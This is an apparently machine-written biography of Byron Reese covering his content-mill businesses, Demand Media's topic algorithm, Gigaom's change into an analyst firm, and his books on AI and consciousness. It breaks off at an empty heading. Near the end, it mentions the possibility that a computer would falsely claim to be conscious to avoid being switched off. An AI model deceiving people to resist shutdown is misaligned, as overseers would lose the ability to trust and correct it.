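# Byron Reese: technology entrepreneur, Gigaom publisher and author on AI and the future

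## From PageWise to Demand Media: the web publishing businesses, 2000 to 2014

Byron Reese is an American entrepreneur and author from Austin, Texas. He built web publishing businesses in the 2000s, later ran the technology research company Gigaom, and now writes and speaks mainly about technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Readers interested in AI usually know him through his podcast, his talks or his 2018 book *The Fourth Age*, about robots, conscious computers and the future of humanity. Before that, he worked on using software to decide which articles were worth paying people to write.

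Much of the published biography of Reese comes from publicity pages, including the claim in Coruzant's *Byron Reese* that his websites have had over a billion visitors combined. The fullest independent account of his early career is Felix Gillette's January 2011 profile for Bloomberg Businessweek, which Low (2011) reposted in *Making Money From Knowledge*. Reese was unavailable for the profile, so Gillette relied on former colleagues, most of whom admired him.

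### Software marketing and the start of PageWise

Reese graduated from Rice University in Houston in 1991 with a degree in economics. He then spent roughly a decade as a marketing executive at software companies in California, Oregon and Texas. One was HotData, an Austin company that sold a subscription service for cleaning up customer records. According to destinationCRM's *HotData Cleanses Customer Files as Simply as Spell Checking*, the service let salespeople correct old addresses and area codes by pressing a button, and it cost about $20 a month per 1,000 contacts.

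Accounts of Reese's part in HotData conflict. The investor-data site Zonebourse lists him as HotData's founder. Gillette mentions only that he worked there in the late 1990s alongside Johnny Anderson, whom destinationCRM names as chief executive. Anderson's title doesn't rule out Reese as founder, but Gillette also places Reese's decision to strike out on his own around 2000, after HotData, which makes the founder credit doubtful.

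Reese started a company in 2000 called Brilliant Pebbles, after a Reagan-era missile defense system, and soon renamed it PageWise. At the time, AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft were competing to own the "portal", the page from which people would begin every visit to the web. Reese bet that if search engines became good enough, people would skip the portal and go straight to whichever page answered their question, such as how to treat a bee sting, and would not much care who had published it. David Hehman, an angel investor in the San Francisco area, helped back the idea.

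PageWise looked for subjects that people were already typing into search engines and offered them to freelancers through its recruiting site, writeforcash.com. On the site's home page, it asked for pieces on programming a universal remote or making a sock monkey. Writers typically earned $10 or $15 an article, with no benefits. PageWise published the articles on a collection of general-interest sites, including Essortment, AllSands and WebGuru, and sold advertising to reach the readers who arrived from search engines. Because none of the articles depended on the news, each could keep earning money for years at almost no further cost. Reporters later used the term "content mills" for businesses like this, which produce very large numbers of cheap articles or videos on topics people search for, while critics preferred "content farms".

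The last step failed almost at once because the internet bubble burst and advertising rates collapsed. PageWise laid off everyone except Reese and the chief technology officer, Peter Handsman. The company still had its articles and readers, so Reese began selling those readers his own products. Handsman told Gillette that Reese came up with something new to sell every week. Reese and Handsman would draft a business plan, put up a website and measure how many people showed interest. Coins and watches failed. Family portraits, which PageWise ordered from low-cost artists in places such as Russia, were hard to expand. Family crests on plaques and wine glasses sold well, as did customizable Italian charm bracelets. In 2002 the company launched Santa Mail, which sold parents a personalized letter from Santa Claus, postmarked North Pole, Alaska, for $9.95.

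Handsman thought Reese's real skill was measuring how ideas performed and being ready to drop them when the numbers were poor. Applying the same habit to article topics later became the core of Reese's work at Demand Media.

Google supplied the missing advertising in 2003, when it launched AdSense. Google sold advertisements, placed them beside related articles on other people's sites and gave the site owners a share of the money. Hehman recalled that PageWise was by then selling $6 million of jewelry a year and that the article income was "just gravy". But in a 2007 talk at the South by Southwest festival, Reese said that Google was paying him more than $100,000 a month for Essortment alone, on articles he had paid for years before. That is his own figure, and it implies more than $1.2 million a year.

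In the summer of 2005 Reese added HappyNews, a site that collected cheerful stories from around the web. Readers liked it, and Paul Farhi of the Washington Post called it "Prozac for the eyes".

### ExpertVillage and the sale

Reese next tried his approach to text publishing on video with ExpertVillage, a new site offering short how-to films. He calculated that Hollywood spent about $1,000 per frame, or thirtieth of a second, and he set out to make video for one cent a frame. In August 2006 the company announced a program to recruit some 5,000 freelance filmmakers, who would pick assignments from a list of search-friendly topics. Reese budgeted $2 million for 75,000 videos over 18 months.

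That budget comes to about $27 a video. At 30 frames a second, a cent a frame is $18 a minute, so $27 pays for about a minute and a half of footage. The plan and the target are therefore consistent, provided the videos were very short. The Hollywood comparison is weaker, because at $1,000 a frame a two-hour film would cost $216 million, which is a blockbuster's budget rather than a typical film's. Reese told a radio interviewer that the company treated video production as a manufacturing process, in which it could study each step and make it cheaper.

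ExpertVillage added videos more slowly than planned. *Demand Media, Inc. v. Unity 4 Humanity, Inc*, a National Arbitration Forum domain-name ruling from November 2007, records 22,954 videos on the site in August 2007, a year into the filmmaker program. At an even pace towards the planned 75,000, the site would have had about 50,000 by then. Still, the videos had drawn nearly 41 million views, and Time magazine had named ExpertVillage one of its 50 best websites of the year.

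By that date Reese had sold the company to Demand Media, which Richard Rosenblatt and the investor Shawn Colo had founded in 2006. Rosenblatt had run Intermix, the parent of Myspace, and arranged its $580 million sale to News Corp. He and Colo raised $355 million and bought several internet businesses, including the how-to site eHow and eNom, a large seller of domain names. According to Handsman, Rosenblatt wanted the method for making cheap video in bulk and cared little for the bracelets or the Santa letters.

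Demand Media announced on June 12, 2007 that it had acquired ExpertVillage. socalTECH's *Demand Media Acquires ExpertVillage.com* (2007) noted that the company disclosed no terms, and some accounts have since put the price at about $20 million. socalTECH's *Demand Media* (2010) reported a lower figure from the company's 2010 filing for its share offering, which said it had bought PageWise in June 2007 for $15.8 million. Both prices refer to the same deal, since the arbitration panel identified Pagewise.com, Inc. as the previous owner of the ExpertVillage name, and PageWise was still writing letters to defend that name the day before the announcement. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the buyer's own filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

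Demand Media got what Rosenblatt wanted. By July 2009 it hosted more than 175,000 videos and had served over a billion video streams. *Demand Media Claims Billions Of Video Views* (socalTECH, 2009) attributed this growth directly to the ExpertVillage purchase.

### The topic-choosing algorithm

Reese became Demand Media's chief innovation officer, and there he built the system for which the press came to know him. Daniel Roth described it in a 2009 article for Wired, which Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes at length. Roth credits Reese with creating the algorithm, which drew on three kinds of data:

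- **Search terms.** Demand Media bought bulk records of what people searched for from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms, and added its own traffic logs.
- **Advertising rates.** The software looked up how much advertisers would pay to appear beside those terms.
- **Competing pages.** It counted how many web pages already covered the subject, because an article on the fifth page of Google's results earns nothing.

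The first program produced short phrases such as "shin splints". A second program, the Knowledge Engine, worked out what people wanted to know about each phrase and checked how much similar titles had earned. Titles with "best" or "how to" did well, while those with "history of" did badly. The process produced a topic and its "lifetime value", the dollar amount the company expected the finished piece to earn.

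When Roth asked Reese for his most valuable topic, Reese said it was where to donate a car in Dallas. Advertisers paid $15 to $20 a click for "donate a car", and Reese said that 17 percent of people clicked on an advertisement when they saw the word "car". At those rates, 100 readers would generate 17 clicks and $255 to $340 in advertising revenue, before Google's share. A writer's fee was about $15. Reese did not know why the topic was specific to Dallas, but the system did not depend on knowing the reason.

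He set out a fuller version in a patent application of December 2008. According to the text reproduced by PatentCut (2014), the method weighs five factors: the size of the audience, the advertising rate, the share of searchers who click on advertisements, the strength of competing pages, and how long the content will keep its value. To judge competition, the software adds up scores for measures such as the price of a click and the number of words in the phrase. It ranks each phrase against the others by percentile and looks up its expected monthly views in a table. In Reese's example, a phrase in the 99th percentile gets 3,456 views a month, and one in the 98th gets 2,999. To estimate longevity, the software assigns the phrase to a category and looks up the lifespan experts have set for it.

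Specialists were not greatly impressed. Domain Name Wire, a trade site for people who buy and sell web addresses, pointed out that most publishers already weighed audience, advertising rates and click rates, and that inexpensive software could do the calculations. It said only the longevity estimate might be new. Bill Slawski, who analyzed search-engine patents, criticized the method on technical grounds in *How Demand Media May Target Keywords for Profitability* (2010). The method assumed that short words face more competition than long ones, which would make "xeric" harder to rank for than "ice cream". It also took website popularity from Alexa, which tracked only people who had chosen to install its toolbar. Reese's main contribution seems to have been combining familiar measures into one automatic process and running it on a very large scale.

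The raw phrases were often clumsy, so human "title proofers" reviewed them before freelancers could claim them, according to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010). Computerwoche's *This blog has not been brought to you by an algorithm* reported that turning keywords into a headline paid 8 cents.

Demand Media's executives told Wired that topics from the algorithm earned 4.9 times as much revenue as topics that people had thought up. In a WNYC Studios radio interview, *News Ex Machina*, Roth rounded this to five and concluded that editors' instincts were "worthless". That conclusion goes too far, because the company was describing its own product and the number measures advertising revenue, which doesn't show whether editors chose better subjects for readers.

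There is also some evidence that the advantage did not extend to the whole business. In *Demand Media's Patents* (2010), a blog analysis of the company's filing, a Demand Media freelancer calculated that the company's own sites earned 1.2 cents per page view in the first half of 2010. The freelancer's own websites, which used no algorithm, usually earned about a cent. At the company's rate, a $15 article needs 1,250 views to cover the writer's fee.

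### The share offering and the content mill dispute

By the summer of 2010, Demand Media had more than 2 million pieces online and was adding over 5,000 a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand*. Its sites drew nearly 59 million visitors that September, compared with 33 million for the New York Times. On January 25, 2011, the company went public at $17 a share, above its initial range of $14 to $16, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011). At the next day's price of $22.61, it was worth $1.9 billion, more than the New York Times Company at $1.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold about half the shares in the offering, and the company received $77.2 million, according to socalTECH's *Demand Media Nets $77.2M From IPO* (2011).

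In 2008 Demand Media's managers told the Los Angeles Times (2008) to expect a healthy profit that year, but the company's 2010 filing, quoted in TheDomains' *Demand Media* (2010), disclosed a net loss in every year since the founding and a total deficit of about $52 million. Gillette gives the 2009 loss as $22.4 million on revenue of $198.4 million, and the loss for the first nine months of 2010 as $6.3 million. The Los Angeles Times, in *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011), puts the losses for the same periods at $30 million and $3 million. Domain Name Wire, working from the original filing, agrees with Gillette on 2009. It also reports that domain names, a business unrelated to Reese's methods, brought in $47.7 million of the $114 million in revenue for the first half of 2010.

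The analyst Matthew Shanahan saw a weakness in Demand Media's business. He told Gillette that the company earned about $1.60 per user, while web publishers tended to become reliably profitable at around $10. The average eHow visitor looked at 1.7 pages and left. These visitors had no loyalty to the site, so the company had to keep attracting new ones from search engines.

Critics were attacking the quality of Demand Media's articles before the offering. According to Poynter (2010), the "content farm" label spread from December 2009. A year later, Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) called the articles "almost designed to be bad" and argued that the company made money by pushing costs below what advertisers would pay, then raising volume enormously. Reason described an eHow video on packing for Spain in which the presenter recommended an umbrella too big for the suitcase. Gabriel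 Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, removed Demand Media's articles from his results after numerous complaints about them.

The other grievance was pay, which reportedly ran from $5 to $15 an article and $20 for a video. Poynter (2009) reported that the company had paid its producers $17 million in a year when it expected $200 million in revenue. The rates look less harsh for someone who worked fast. The freelancer with the blog tried to finish a $15 article in 20 minutes, which would come to $45 an hour, but did not always manage it. Because the fee rewarded speed, a writer who researched a subject properly would have earned far less an hour, which connects the complaint about pay to the one about quality.

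Nieman Lab reported that Rosenblatt strongly denied the company was a content farm. At a 2010 conference, Reese made light of the fear of machines being in charge by showing a slide from *The Terminator*. Demand Media answered formally in its annual report for 2011, *Form 10-K*, stating that applicants had to submit writing samples and show experience, and that editors checked each article's language, facts and references before publication. Those checks may well have existed, but they cannot have been thorough. The freelancer put the full cost of a $15 article at about $20, which leaves about $5 for everyone who chose the title and edited the text.

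Demand Media relied on Google for most of its readers and, according to its annual report, for 29 percent of its revenue in 2010 and 33 percent in 2011. Four days before the share sale, Matt Cutts, the engineer who led Google's search quality team, wrote that users wanted "even stronger action on content farms". Google then changed its ranking methods repeatedly during 2011. Demand Media told investors that some of the changes had substantially reduced the number of visitors Google sent it, mainly because traffic to eHow began to fall in the second quarter.

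The company responded by changing how it produced and distributed its material, and it reported spending less on new eHow content. In November 2011, *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) reported that analysts were encouraged by the results but freelancers were unhappy. Despite the damage, Demand Media described 2011 as a record financial year, and eHow still had over 48 million visitors in the United States in January 2012. But the company could no longer assume, as PageWise had, that a cheap article would keep its place in the search results for years.

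### Patents and departure

Trea's *Byron William Reese* lists seven United States patents by Reese from this period, all of which he assigned to Demand Media. No other inventor has as many of the company's 27 patents, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Demand Media*. The seven cover only four subjects because several are later versions of earlier filings.

| Subject | Patent numbers and years granted |
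|---|---|
| Ranking search terms by expected profit | 8,001,131 (2011); 8,200,678 (2012); 8,819,032 (2014) |
| Using individuals to produce a result of a requested accuracy | 8,290,812 (2012); 9,330,393 (2016) |
| Choosing titles for new content | 8,706,738 (2014) |
| Building playlists from content data and user settings | 9,389,754 (2016) |

Reese's patent *Systems, methods and machine readable mediums to select a title* (2014) describes software that needs little information about a subject to choose a title. According to the abstract, the program takes titles from existing web pages, counts how often each one appears and how many pages link to it, and marks for publication any title that scores above a threshold.

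Publicity biographies also credit Reese with five early companies, of which three were sold and two went public. Filings and reporting confirm one sale, of PageWise, and one stock-market listing, of Demand Media. Rosenblatt and Colo founded Demand Media, and Reese joined it by selling them his own company, so the claim holds only under a generous definition of which companies were his.

It is unclear when he left, but he was still chief innovation officer in January 2011. By 2014 he had founded Knowingly, a new web publishing company in Austin, with Howard Love and Hehman, his backer from the first days of PageWise, according to Zonebourse's *Provenance du réseau au premier degré de Byron Reese*.

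## Knowingly and the revival of Gigaom

Knowingly started with two small, largely unrelated products. Correctica caught errors in documents and websites that spell checkers miss, and iForetold let people log predictions, according to Built In's *Austin's Knowingly to revive and acquire Gigaom* (2015). A spell checker will pass "form" where the writer meant "from" because both words are in its dictionary. Ingram (2015), in *Can a news site be reborn?*, cited a former client who said that Correctica's algorithms predicted the most likely spelling and grammar mistakes and then looked for them. People used iForetold to make predictions about celebrities, current events and politics.

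It is unclear what became of either product. SiliconANGLE's *GigaOm acquired by company led by ex-Demand Media CIO Byron Reece* (2015) dismissed Correctica as a Grammarly clone no one had heard of. By 2020, the company presented itself purely as a research business.

The available funding figures come from a startup database on a Spanish government site, not from filings. startups.one.gob.es' *Knowingly Corp* lists four equity rounds, which total about $12.4 million, and two loans worth $1.6 million. The largest round was $7.5 million. Another, of $3.2 million, valued the company at $37.5 million, apparently in 2019. The entry lists no investors and places the headquarters in Houston rather than Austin, so the figures should be treated with some caution. The rounds are also undated, so it is impossible to tell how much money Knowingly had in May 2015, when it became more widely known by buying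 Gigaom.

### Buying the name and the archive

Gigaom was a technology news business that had collapsed two months earlier. Om Malik, a technology journalist, had started it alone as a blog and turned it into a company in 2006. It also ran conferences and sold subscriptions to research from a network of more than 200 analysts. Ingram reported that it had borrowed as much as $10 million without making a profit. On March 9, 2015, it ceased all operations and told readers in a notice that it had become "unable to pay its creditors in full", as quoted in Cottrill Research's *Gigaom Saved By Knowingly Corp*.

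Ingram, who had written for Gigaom for five years, argued on his own blog that the newsroom had done better than many others. The research arm was the part that failed, he said, because it never earned enough to justify the money investors and creditors had put into building it. He had not seen the detailed accounts, so this is only his informed opinion.

Knowingly announced the purchase in a post dated May 22, and the press reported it on May 26. The deal covered the website and the content library. Talking Biz News reproduced the statement in which the company promised to relaunch on August 15 and change almost nothing before then. Mullin (2015) reported for the journalism institute Poynter that former staff had not known a sale was coming and that Knowingly would not disclose the price.

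Ingram concluded that Knowingly had probably paid less than $1 million. People who had considered buying the editorial business told him that the asking price started at $6 million and fell to $1 million, and that many bidders still dropped out, partly because the staff had left.

That could have been a reasonable price for a buyer with Reese's background. The closed site still got about 80,000 page views a day. At 1.2 cents a view, the rate a freelancer had worked out for Demand Media's own sites, that traffic would bring in about $350,000 a year. A $1 million purchase would then pay for itself in about three years without any new articles, provided the old ones kept their readers. But much technology news dates quickly, so the traffic would probably have shrunk.

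A source who knew about the purchase told Ingram that Reese planned to make Gigaom's "evergreen" articles on popular topics easier to find, and later to commission similar background pieces instead of news. Reese declined to discuss his plans.

In July, Knowingly also bought the Gigaom Research brand. Stowe Boyd, its former lead researcher, joined Reese to set up a new research operation, also due to open on August 15, according to Daily Research News Online's *Tech Specialist Gigaom Bought by Knowingly* (2015). Neither announcement mentioned the conferences, so Knowingly seems not to have bought the events business.

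The two deals gave Knowingly a well-known name and an archive of about 200,000 articles, but not the people who had produced them. Fortune (2015) had announced in April that it was hiring six former Gigaom journalists, including Stacey Higginbotham, who covered internet-connected devices. The analyst network had broken up when the parent company failed, leaving its research projects unfinished.

### Doubts about the relaunch

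Malik learned of the sale while traveling in Iceland. In *The last chapter* (Malik, 2015), he wrote that the new owners had promised to keep Gigaom's editorial standards and that he hoped they would. He added that those standards came from a culture his former colleagues had worked hard to maintain, and that almost all of them now had other jobs.

SiliconANGLE, a rival technology site, was much harsher. Its writer objected to a "content farm" executive taking over Gigaom and said that better-qualified companies had wanted it. The article relied heavily on anonymous sources and the writer's affection for the old site, but the main concern was fair. Demand Media's readers had arrived from search engines, while Gigaom's had come for particular reporters.

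Reese's public response focused on Gigaom's purpose and did not address the staffing problem. In Knowingly's statement, he called Gigaom "second to none in what it does" and said it would continue "humanizing the impact of technology". He described the present as "the great turning point of all of human history" and predicted that technology would make the world more prosperous, fair and just, a change Gigaom would document.

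The site's new editorial adviser gave a more practical reply in Gigaom's *Turning the lights back on* (2015). Reese wanted to restore the news site "to its prior glory", but this would take time because it meant building an editorial team. Until then, the adviser would write alongside some freelancers and a few columnists, and Reese would contribute interviews with notable people in technology. The adviser also wrote that Gigaom was not chasing page views for now, which seems to conflict with the evergreen plan that Ingram's source had described. Both could be true if the old articles were meant to pay for the new ones.

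The full relaunch that Knowingly had promised for August 15 did not happen. *The rebirth, kind of, of GigaOm* (Roush, 2015) excerpts an article about the site that Laura Hazard Owen, a former managing editor of Gigaom, wrote for Nieman Lab that September. The adviser, Tom Cheredar, told her that the site "definitely hasn't relaunched", since that would require full-time reporters and editors. Owen found a mixture of product stories, comments on the news and long interviews by Reese, with no obvious theme and little of the old site's spark. She described herself as "100 percent biased", but Cheredar, who was working for Knowingly, agreed with her main point that Gigaom had no newsroom.

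### From news site to analyst firm

Gigaom became an analyst firm, selling businesses research reports and advice on technology products, and never rebuilt its newsroom. Research, the part of the old business that Ingram blamed for the collapse, was now the main business. Gigaom (2022) later divided the company's history into "GigaOm 1.0", the media company that many people still remembered, and "GigaOm 2.0", the analyst firm.

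The present firm differs from the old research arm largely in its source of revenue. The old arm sold subscriptions to individuals and companies that wanted to understand a market, while the present firm earns money from the vendors whose products it writes about. Its best-known publication is the Radar report, which compares the suppliers of one type of product. Mellor (2026), in *GigaOm object radar has 26 platform players vs Seagate*, described a report on object storage, a way to store very large amounts of data such as video and backups. Analysts score each supplier on key features, then place it on a circular chart with leaders in the ring nearest the center, challengers in the middle ring and entrants in the outer ring. A supplier's position also shows whether it offers a broad platform or a few special features, and whether it leans towards maturity or innovation. An arrow shows how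 fast it is progressing.

Suppliers can then pay to use the result. GigaOm's *Our Solutions* lists these among its products:

| Product | What the vendor pays for |
|---|---|
| Radar license | Unlimited promotional use of a report until the license expires |
| Benchmark report | A test of the vendor's claim about its own product |
| Battlecards | Comparisons with competitors for the vendor's sales team |
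| Workshops and appearances | Sales training, and analysts who speak at the vendor's events |

This is a better business than the one Reese ran at PageWise. PageWise earned about a cent each time someone found one of its cheap articles through a search engine, whereas a Gigaom report that covers 27 suppliers can earn up to 27 license fees, even if few people read it. But a supplier will only pay to quote a rating if its customers respect the firm that gave it, which helps explain why the Gigaom name was still valuable without its reporters.

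It also means that Gigaom rates companies it hopes to sell to. The firm calls itself independent, and one of its analysts said in Spotlight AR's *A Spotlight On GigaOm* that it stands out because its analysts have worked with technology themselves. Gigaom does sometimes lower its ratings, and in its 2026 object storage report it moved Cloudian and WEKA from leader to challenger. But it rated 11 of the 27 suppliers in that report as leaders, 15 as challengers and one as an entrant, so nearly every company had a result it could advertise. That might just mean the analysts leave out weak products.

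### Ben Book and the change of chief executive

On June 17, 2020, Gigaom (2020) announced that Ben Book had become chief executive. It reported that revenue had grown 40 percent in a year and that analyst reports accounted for 90 percent of the growth, which means reports brought in at least a quarter of the new total. The company gave no dollar amounts, so it could have been growing from a small base. It named Microsoft, IBM, Bank of America and JP Morgan among its clients and claimed more than two million readers a month.

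The announcement called Book a "co-founder of Gigaom", and an older version of GigaOm's *Our Team* page gave his title as "CEO & Co-Founder", but neither explained the term. Book cannot have co-founded the original Gigaom if Malik started it alone, and accounts of Knowingly's founding name Reese, Howard Love and David Hehman, not Book. The term most likely means that Book helped set up the analyst firm that took over the Gigaom name after 2015.

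The company continued to grow under Book. In 2022 it said it had ten times as many staff as before and covered as many technology categories as the biggest analyst firms, though it did not say how many people it employed.

Gigaom was still publishing in 2026, when its object storage report covered 27 suppliers, up from 22 in 2025. Its leadership has changed again since Book's appointment. GigaOm's *Howard Holton* lists Holton as chief executive and carries a banner in memory of Malik, who died in June 2026. The newer version of GigaOm's *Our Team* lists Tom Garske as chief executive and Holton only as an analyst, so Garske probably succeeded him. GigaOm's *Tom Garske* lists Garske as chief technology officer, presumably his earlier post. The newer list of leaders includes neither Book nor Reese.

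### Reese's business roles since 2020

Reese had been chief executive and publisher of Gigaom, according to an undated World Economic Forum biography, which also mentions his podcast, *Voices in AI*. The 2020 announcement did not mention him. By 2022, Coruzant was introducing him as "Founder & Author", and his publisher BenBella Books describes him as an Austin-based entrepreneur.

Zonebourse lists one current position for Reese, chief executive and director of Knowingly Holdings, which it describes as an internet publishing company. It lists his job at Knowingly Corp. as ended. The entry is weak evidence that he is running an active business, because it gives no start date and Zonebourse is also the source of the doubtful claim that he founded HotData.

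It is also unclear whether Reese still owns part of Gigaom. An undated footer on Gigaom's website names Knowingly Corporation, with an address in Englewood, Colorado, which suggests the company he founded kept the business after he stopped running it. When Malik died, Gigaom wrote that it had "changed hands, names, and business models" since he stepped away. That could refer to a later sale, but Knowingly's 2015 purchase would be enough to explain it.

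## The books, from Infinite Progress to We Are Agora

Reese was still Demand Media's chief innovation officer when Greenleaf Book Group Press published his first book, *Infinite Progress*, in March 2013. He wrote it in the evenings over six months, according to del Valle (2013), in *Innovation officer optimistic about role of technology, Internet in our future*. Over the next decade, he shifted from writing about what technology will do for people to writing about what humans are.

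### Infinite Progress

In *Infinite Progress*, Reese argues that the internet and technology will end ignorance, disease, poverty, hunger and war. He reasons that new technologies have solved seemingly insoluble problems before, and that technology is now improving faster than ever, so "we should expect all the problems that technology can solve to be solved", as he put it in CultureMap Austin's *Futurist Byron Reese speaks at SXSW*. Reese accepts that this applies only to technical problems, and writes that technology won't cure envy or pride. He therefore has to show that the five problems in the book are technical.

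His main tool against ignorance and disease is the "Digital Echo", a complete record of what a person has done, where they have been and how their body has behaved. *Silicon Gospel* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2013) explains that everyone's records would go anonymously into one worldwide memory, and software would search it for the choices that had worked out best. Reese builds on the example of Amazon's product recommendations, but the idea also resembles his work at Demand Media, where software used people's searches to choose topics for writers.

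Reese expects cheap energy, robots and free enterprise to end poverty, and genetic engineering and automated farms to end hunger. He lists 43 developments that should make war less likely, including Facebook. He also predicts that food and energy will be free, that everyone will have a guaranteed income and that English will be the only language. CultureMap Austin's list gives no dates for these predictions, so it is hard to say whether any of them has failed.

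The Los Angeles Review of Books critic objected that Reese recasts nearly every problem as a technical one. Reese's own evidence on hunger supports this objection. He writes that people now starve "not because they have no food but because they have no money". He also cites a finding, reported in the New York Journal of Books review of *Infinite Progress*, that 78 percent of malnourished children under five lived in countries with food surpluses. Growing more food would not, by itself, have fed those children. Reese says that hunger will end when leading nations treat food as a human right, which is a political decision.

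His best reply would be that if machines make food almost free, a poor family needs little money to eat, and governments need little generosity to help. That could work in a country at peace, but it would not help people whom an army has cut off from food. Ending hunger therefore depends partly on ending war, and Reese offers no single technology for doing that.

The New York Journal of Books reviewer thought Reese wrote well but was "selective in the facts he cites". The Los Angeles Review of Books critic was contemptuous throughout and complained that a book with such large claims had no real bibliography. Reese had quoted two paragraphs of figures from Wikipedia and said he had verified them, but the critic looked up the page and found it full of "citation needed" notices.

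### The Fourth Age

Atria Books published *The Fourth Age* on April 24, 2018, according to NetGalley. In it, Reese claims that technology has fundamentally changed human life only three times, and that AI and robots are about to do so again.

| Age | Began | Technologies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 years ago | Fire and language | Larger brains and shared knowledge |
| Second | 10,000 years ago | Agriculture | Cities, warfare and the division of labor |
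| Third | 5,000 years ago | Writing and the wheel | Nation states |
| Fourth | Now | AI and robots | Machines that take over thought and physical work |

In *The Fourth Age*, a 2020 interview on the podcast This Anthro Life, Reese described several of these changes as outsourcing. Cooking does part of the work of digestion, and writing does part of the work of memory. He said agriculture mattered mainly because people who settled in cities could specialize and so produce more than they needed to survive. Writing and the wheel then let rulers issue laws, move troops and collect taxes. In his view, AI and robots open a fourth age because they would outsource thought and action. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they are the smartest animals on it, so a machine that thinks would affect the source of their dominance.

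Reese defends such a short list in *The Fourth Age* by pointing out how familiar the ancient world looks. Assyrian toddlers pulled toy horses on strings, Roman gladiators endorsed swords, and a Greek satirist described a bore who recounts his supper dish by dish. These examples show that human nature has changed little, but they leave out much about how people live. In rich countries, most people no longer farm and few parents lose a child, and both changes came thousands of years after the wheel. Reese had given recent inventions more weight in *Infinite Progress*, where he wrote that the printing press led to the Reformation and that air conditioning weakened ties between neighbors. He told the podcast that his choice of turning points was "so arguable", but the rest of the book does not depend on that choice being right.

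### Three questions for the reader

Most of the book concerns whether machines could ever think and feel as people do. Reese introduces the problem with a story from the Second World War, which AI and Faith's *The Fourth Age* quotes at length. Islanders in Melanesia saw American troops build runways and receive planes full of goods. The islanders built their own runways and control towers out of bamboo, but no planes came. Reese asks whether people trying to build a conscious computer are making the same mistake, copying the outward form of a mind without whatever makes it work. He asks the same about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

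He gives the reader a multiple-choice test instead of answering. The test appeared online as a three-part excerpt, *The Big Questions* (2018), and its first question is what the universe consists of. Monists think there is only physical matter and that physics ultimately explains everything, including consciousness. Dualists think there is also something else, such as souls or mental experience. To help readers choose, Reese borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a gray room. If she learns something when she first sees color, Reese argues, then experience involves something beyond physics.

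Reese then asks whether people are machines, animals or humans. He uses "animals" to mean that living things have some quality no machine has, and "humans" to mean that people have something further, such as consciousness or a soul. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's teleporter, which takes a traveler apart cell by cell and builds an identical person on Mars. Someone who thinks people are machines should be happy to step in, while anyone who refuses has to explain what the teleporter would fail to copy.

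Finally, Reese asks what the "self" is. It could be a trick of the brain, which blends the senses into one experience and lets its parts "have the floor" one at a time, with nobody in charge. It could be an emergent mind, something brain cells produce together that none of them has alone, as ants run a colony without a leader. Or it could be a soul.

Suppose that two readers, Anna and Ben, take the test. Anna thinks Mary learns nothing new, would use the teleporter and regards the self as a trick of the brain. She sees the brain as a machine that produces consciousness, so she thinks another machine could do it too and that the remaining problems are engineering ones. Ben thinks Mary does learn something, believes the person on Mars would be a stranger and identifies himself with his soul. He thinks a computer can measure temperature but will never feel warmth, however fast its chips become.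 If a computer then announces that it is conscious, neither reader has a reason to switch sides. Anna will want to know how it works, while Ben will assume that someone programmed it well.

This is a useful way to show why people who know the same facts about AI can disagree so completely, but the answers settle less than Reese suggests. Many philosophers who are not dualists accept that Mary gains something, such as the ability to recognize red or a new way of grasping a fact she already knew. Dualism doesn't rule out conscious machines either. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks physics alone cannot explain consciousness, but that a computer could have it.

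The method also works much better for consciousness than for intelligence. AI and Faith's reviewer concluded that the case for or against AGI is "about beliefs" rather than scientific projections. But AGI depends on what a machine can do, and researchers can measure that without knowing whether it feels anything. Ben could go on believing in souls even if a computer outperformed him at every intellectual task.

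Reviewers mostly liked *The Fourth Age* and praised its questions more than its conclusions. In a short review that the Star Tribune reprinted, The New York Times called it "entertaining and engaging" and said it forced readers to challenge their preconceptions. The Times found the possibility of doom "quite palpable", whereas Booklist called the book "certainly optimistic". The summary service getAbstract gave it an editorial rating of 8.

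### Reese's own doubts about conscious machines

Reese was more direct about his opinion in the 2020 interview. He was "unconvinced" that people are machines, and therefore that anyone can build a machine with all their abilities. He said he had no reason to believe people are machines, but he did not claim to know that they aren't. Almost all the guests on his podcast thought they are. His book editor found the guests' view so odd that he wrote in the margin of the manuscript, "come on, does anybody really believe that?"

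Reese gave three reasons for his doubt:

- Nobody understands how the brain stores memories or produces thoughts. Researchers have struggled for years to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons.
- Nobody knows how a brain gives rise to a mind, with emotions and a sense of humor.
- Nobody knows what a scientific explanation of consciousness would even look like.

These gaps in knowledge do not show that a thinking machine is impossible. Reese also weakened the argument from the brain when he said in the same interview that AI research had taken almost nothing useful from the study of human reasoning. If engineers can make progress without understanding the brain, the worm is poor evidence against AGI. It is better evidence against anyone who claims to know that they have built a conscious machine.

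His examples of what computers couldn't do are out of date. He said that until recently he had never found a chatbot that could tell him whether a nickel or the sun is bigger, and that AI could not ask what someone meant by an ambiguous question. Current chatbots do both easily. His doubts about consciousness have held up better because they never depended on what computers could do.

In another excerpt from the book, *Who Is Conscious?* (2018), he had explained why consciousness is hard to test for. He thought the problem was solvable for humans, because researchers can compare people known to be conscious with patients who may not be. A good test would have changed the life of Martin Pistorius, who lay awake but unable to move for years while his caregivers thought he was unaware. There is no such comparison group for computers. Engineers who made a conscious computer on purpose would presumably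 understand consciousness well enough to test for it, but a machine that became conscious by accident would be harder to test.

Reese thought a computer was bound to claim consciousness someday. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, published a conversation in which the company's LaMDA chatbot did so. Reese had advised in 2020 giving such a machine the benefit of the doubt, because the alternative might be to enslave conscious beings. He recalled that American doctors used to operate on babies without anesthesia because they believed babies felt no pain. But he also recognized that a computer might say it was alive just because that kept people from switching it off. A chatbot that learned to write from human text can produce such claims without feeling anything, so his rule would protect many machines that don't need it. He seems to have considered that a smaller mistake than enslaving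 conscious ones.

### Wasted and Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think

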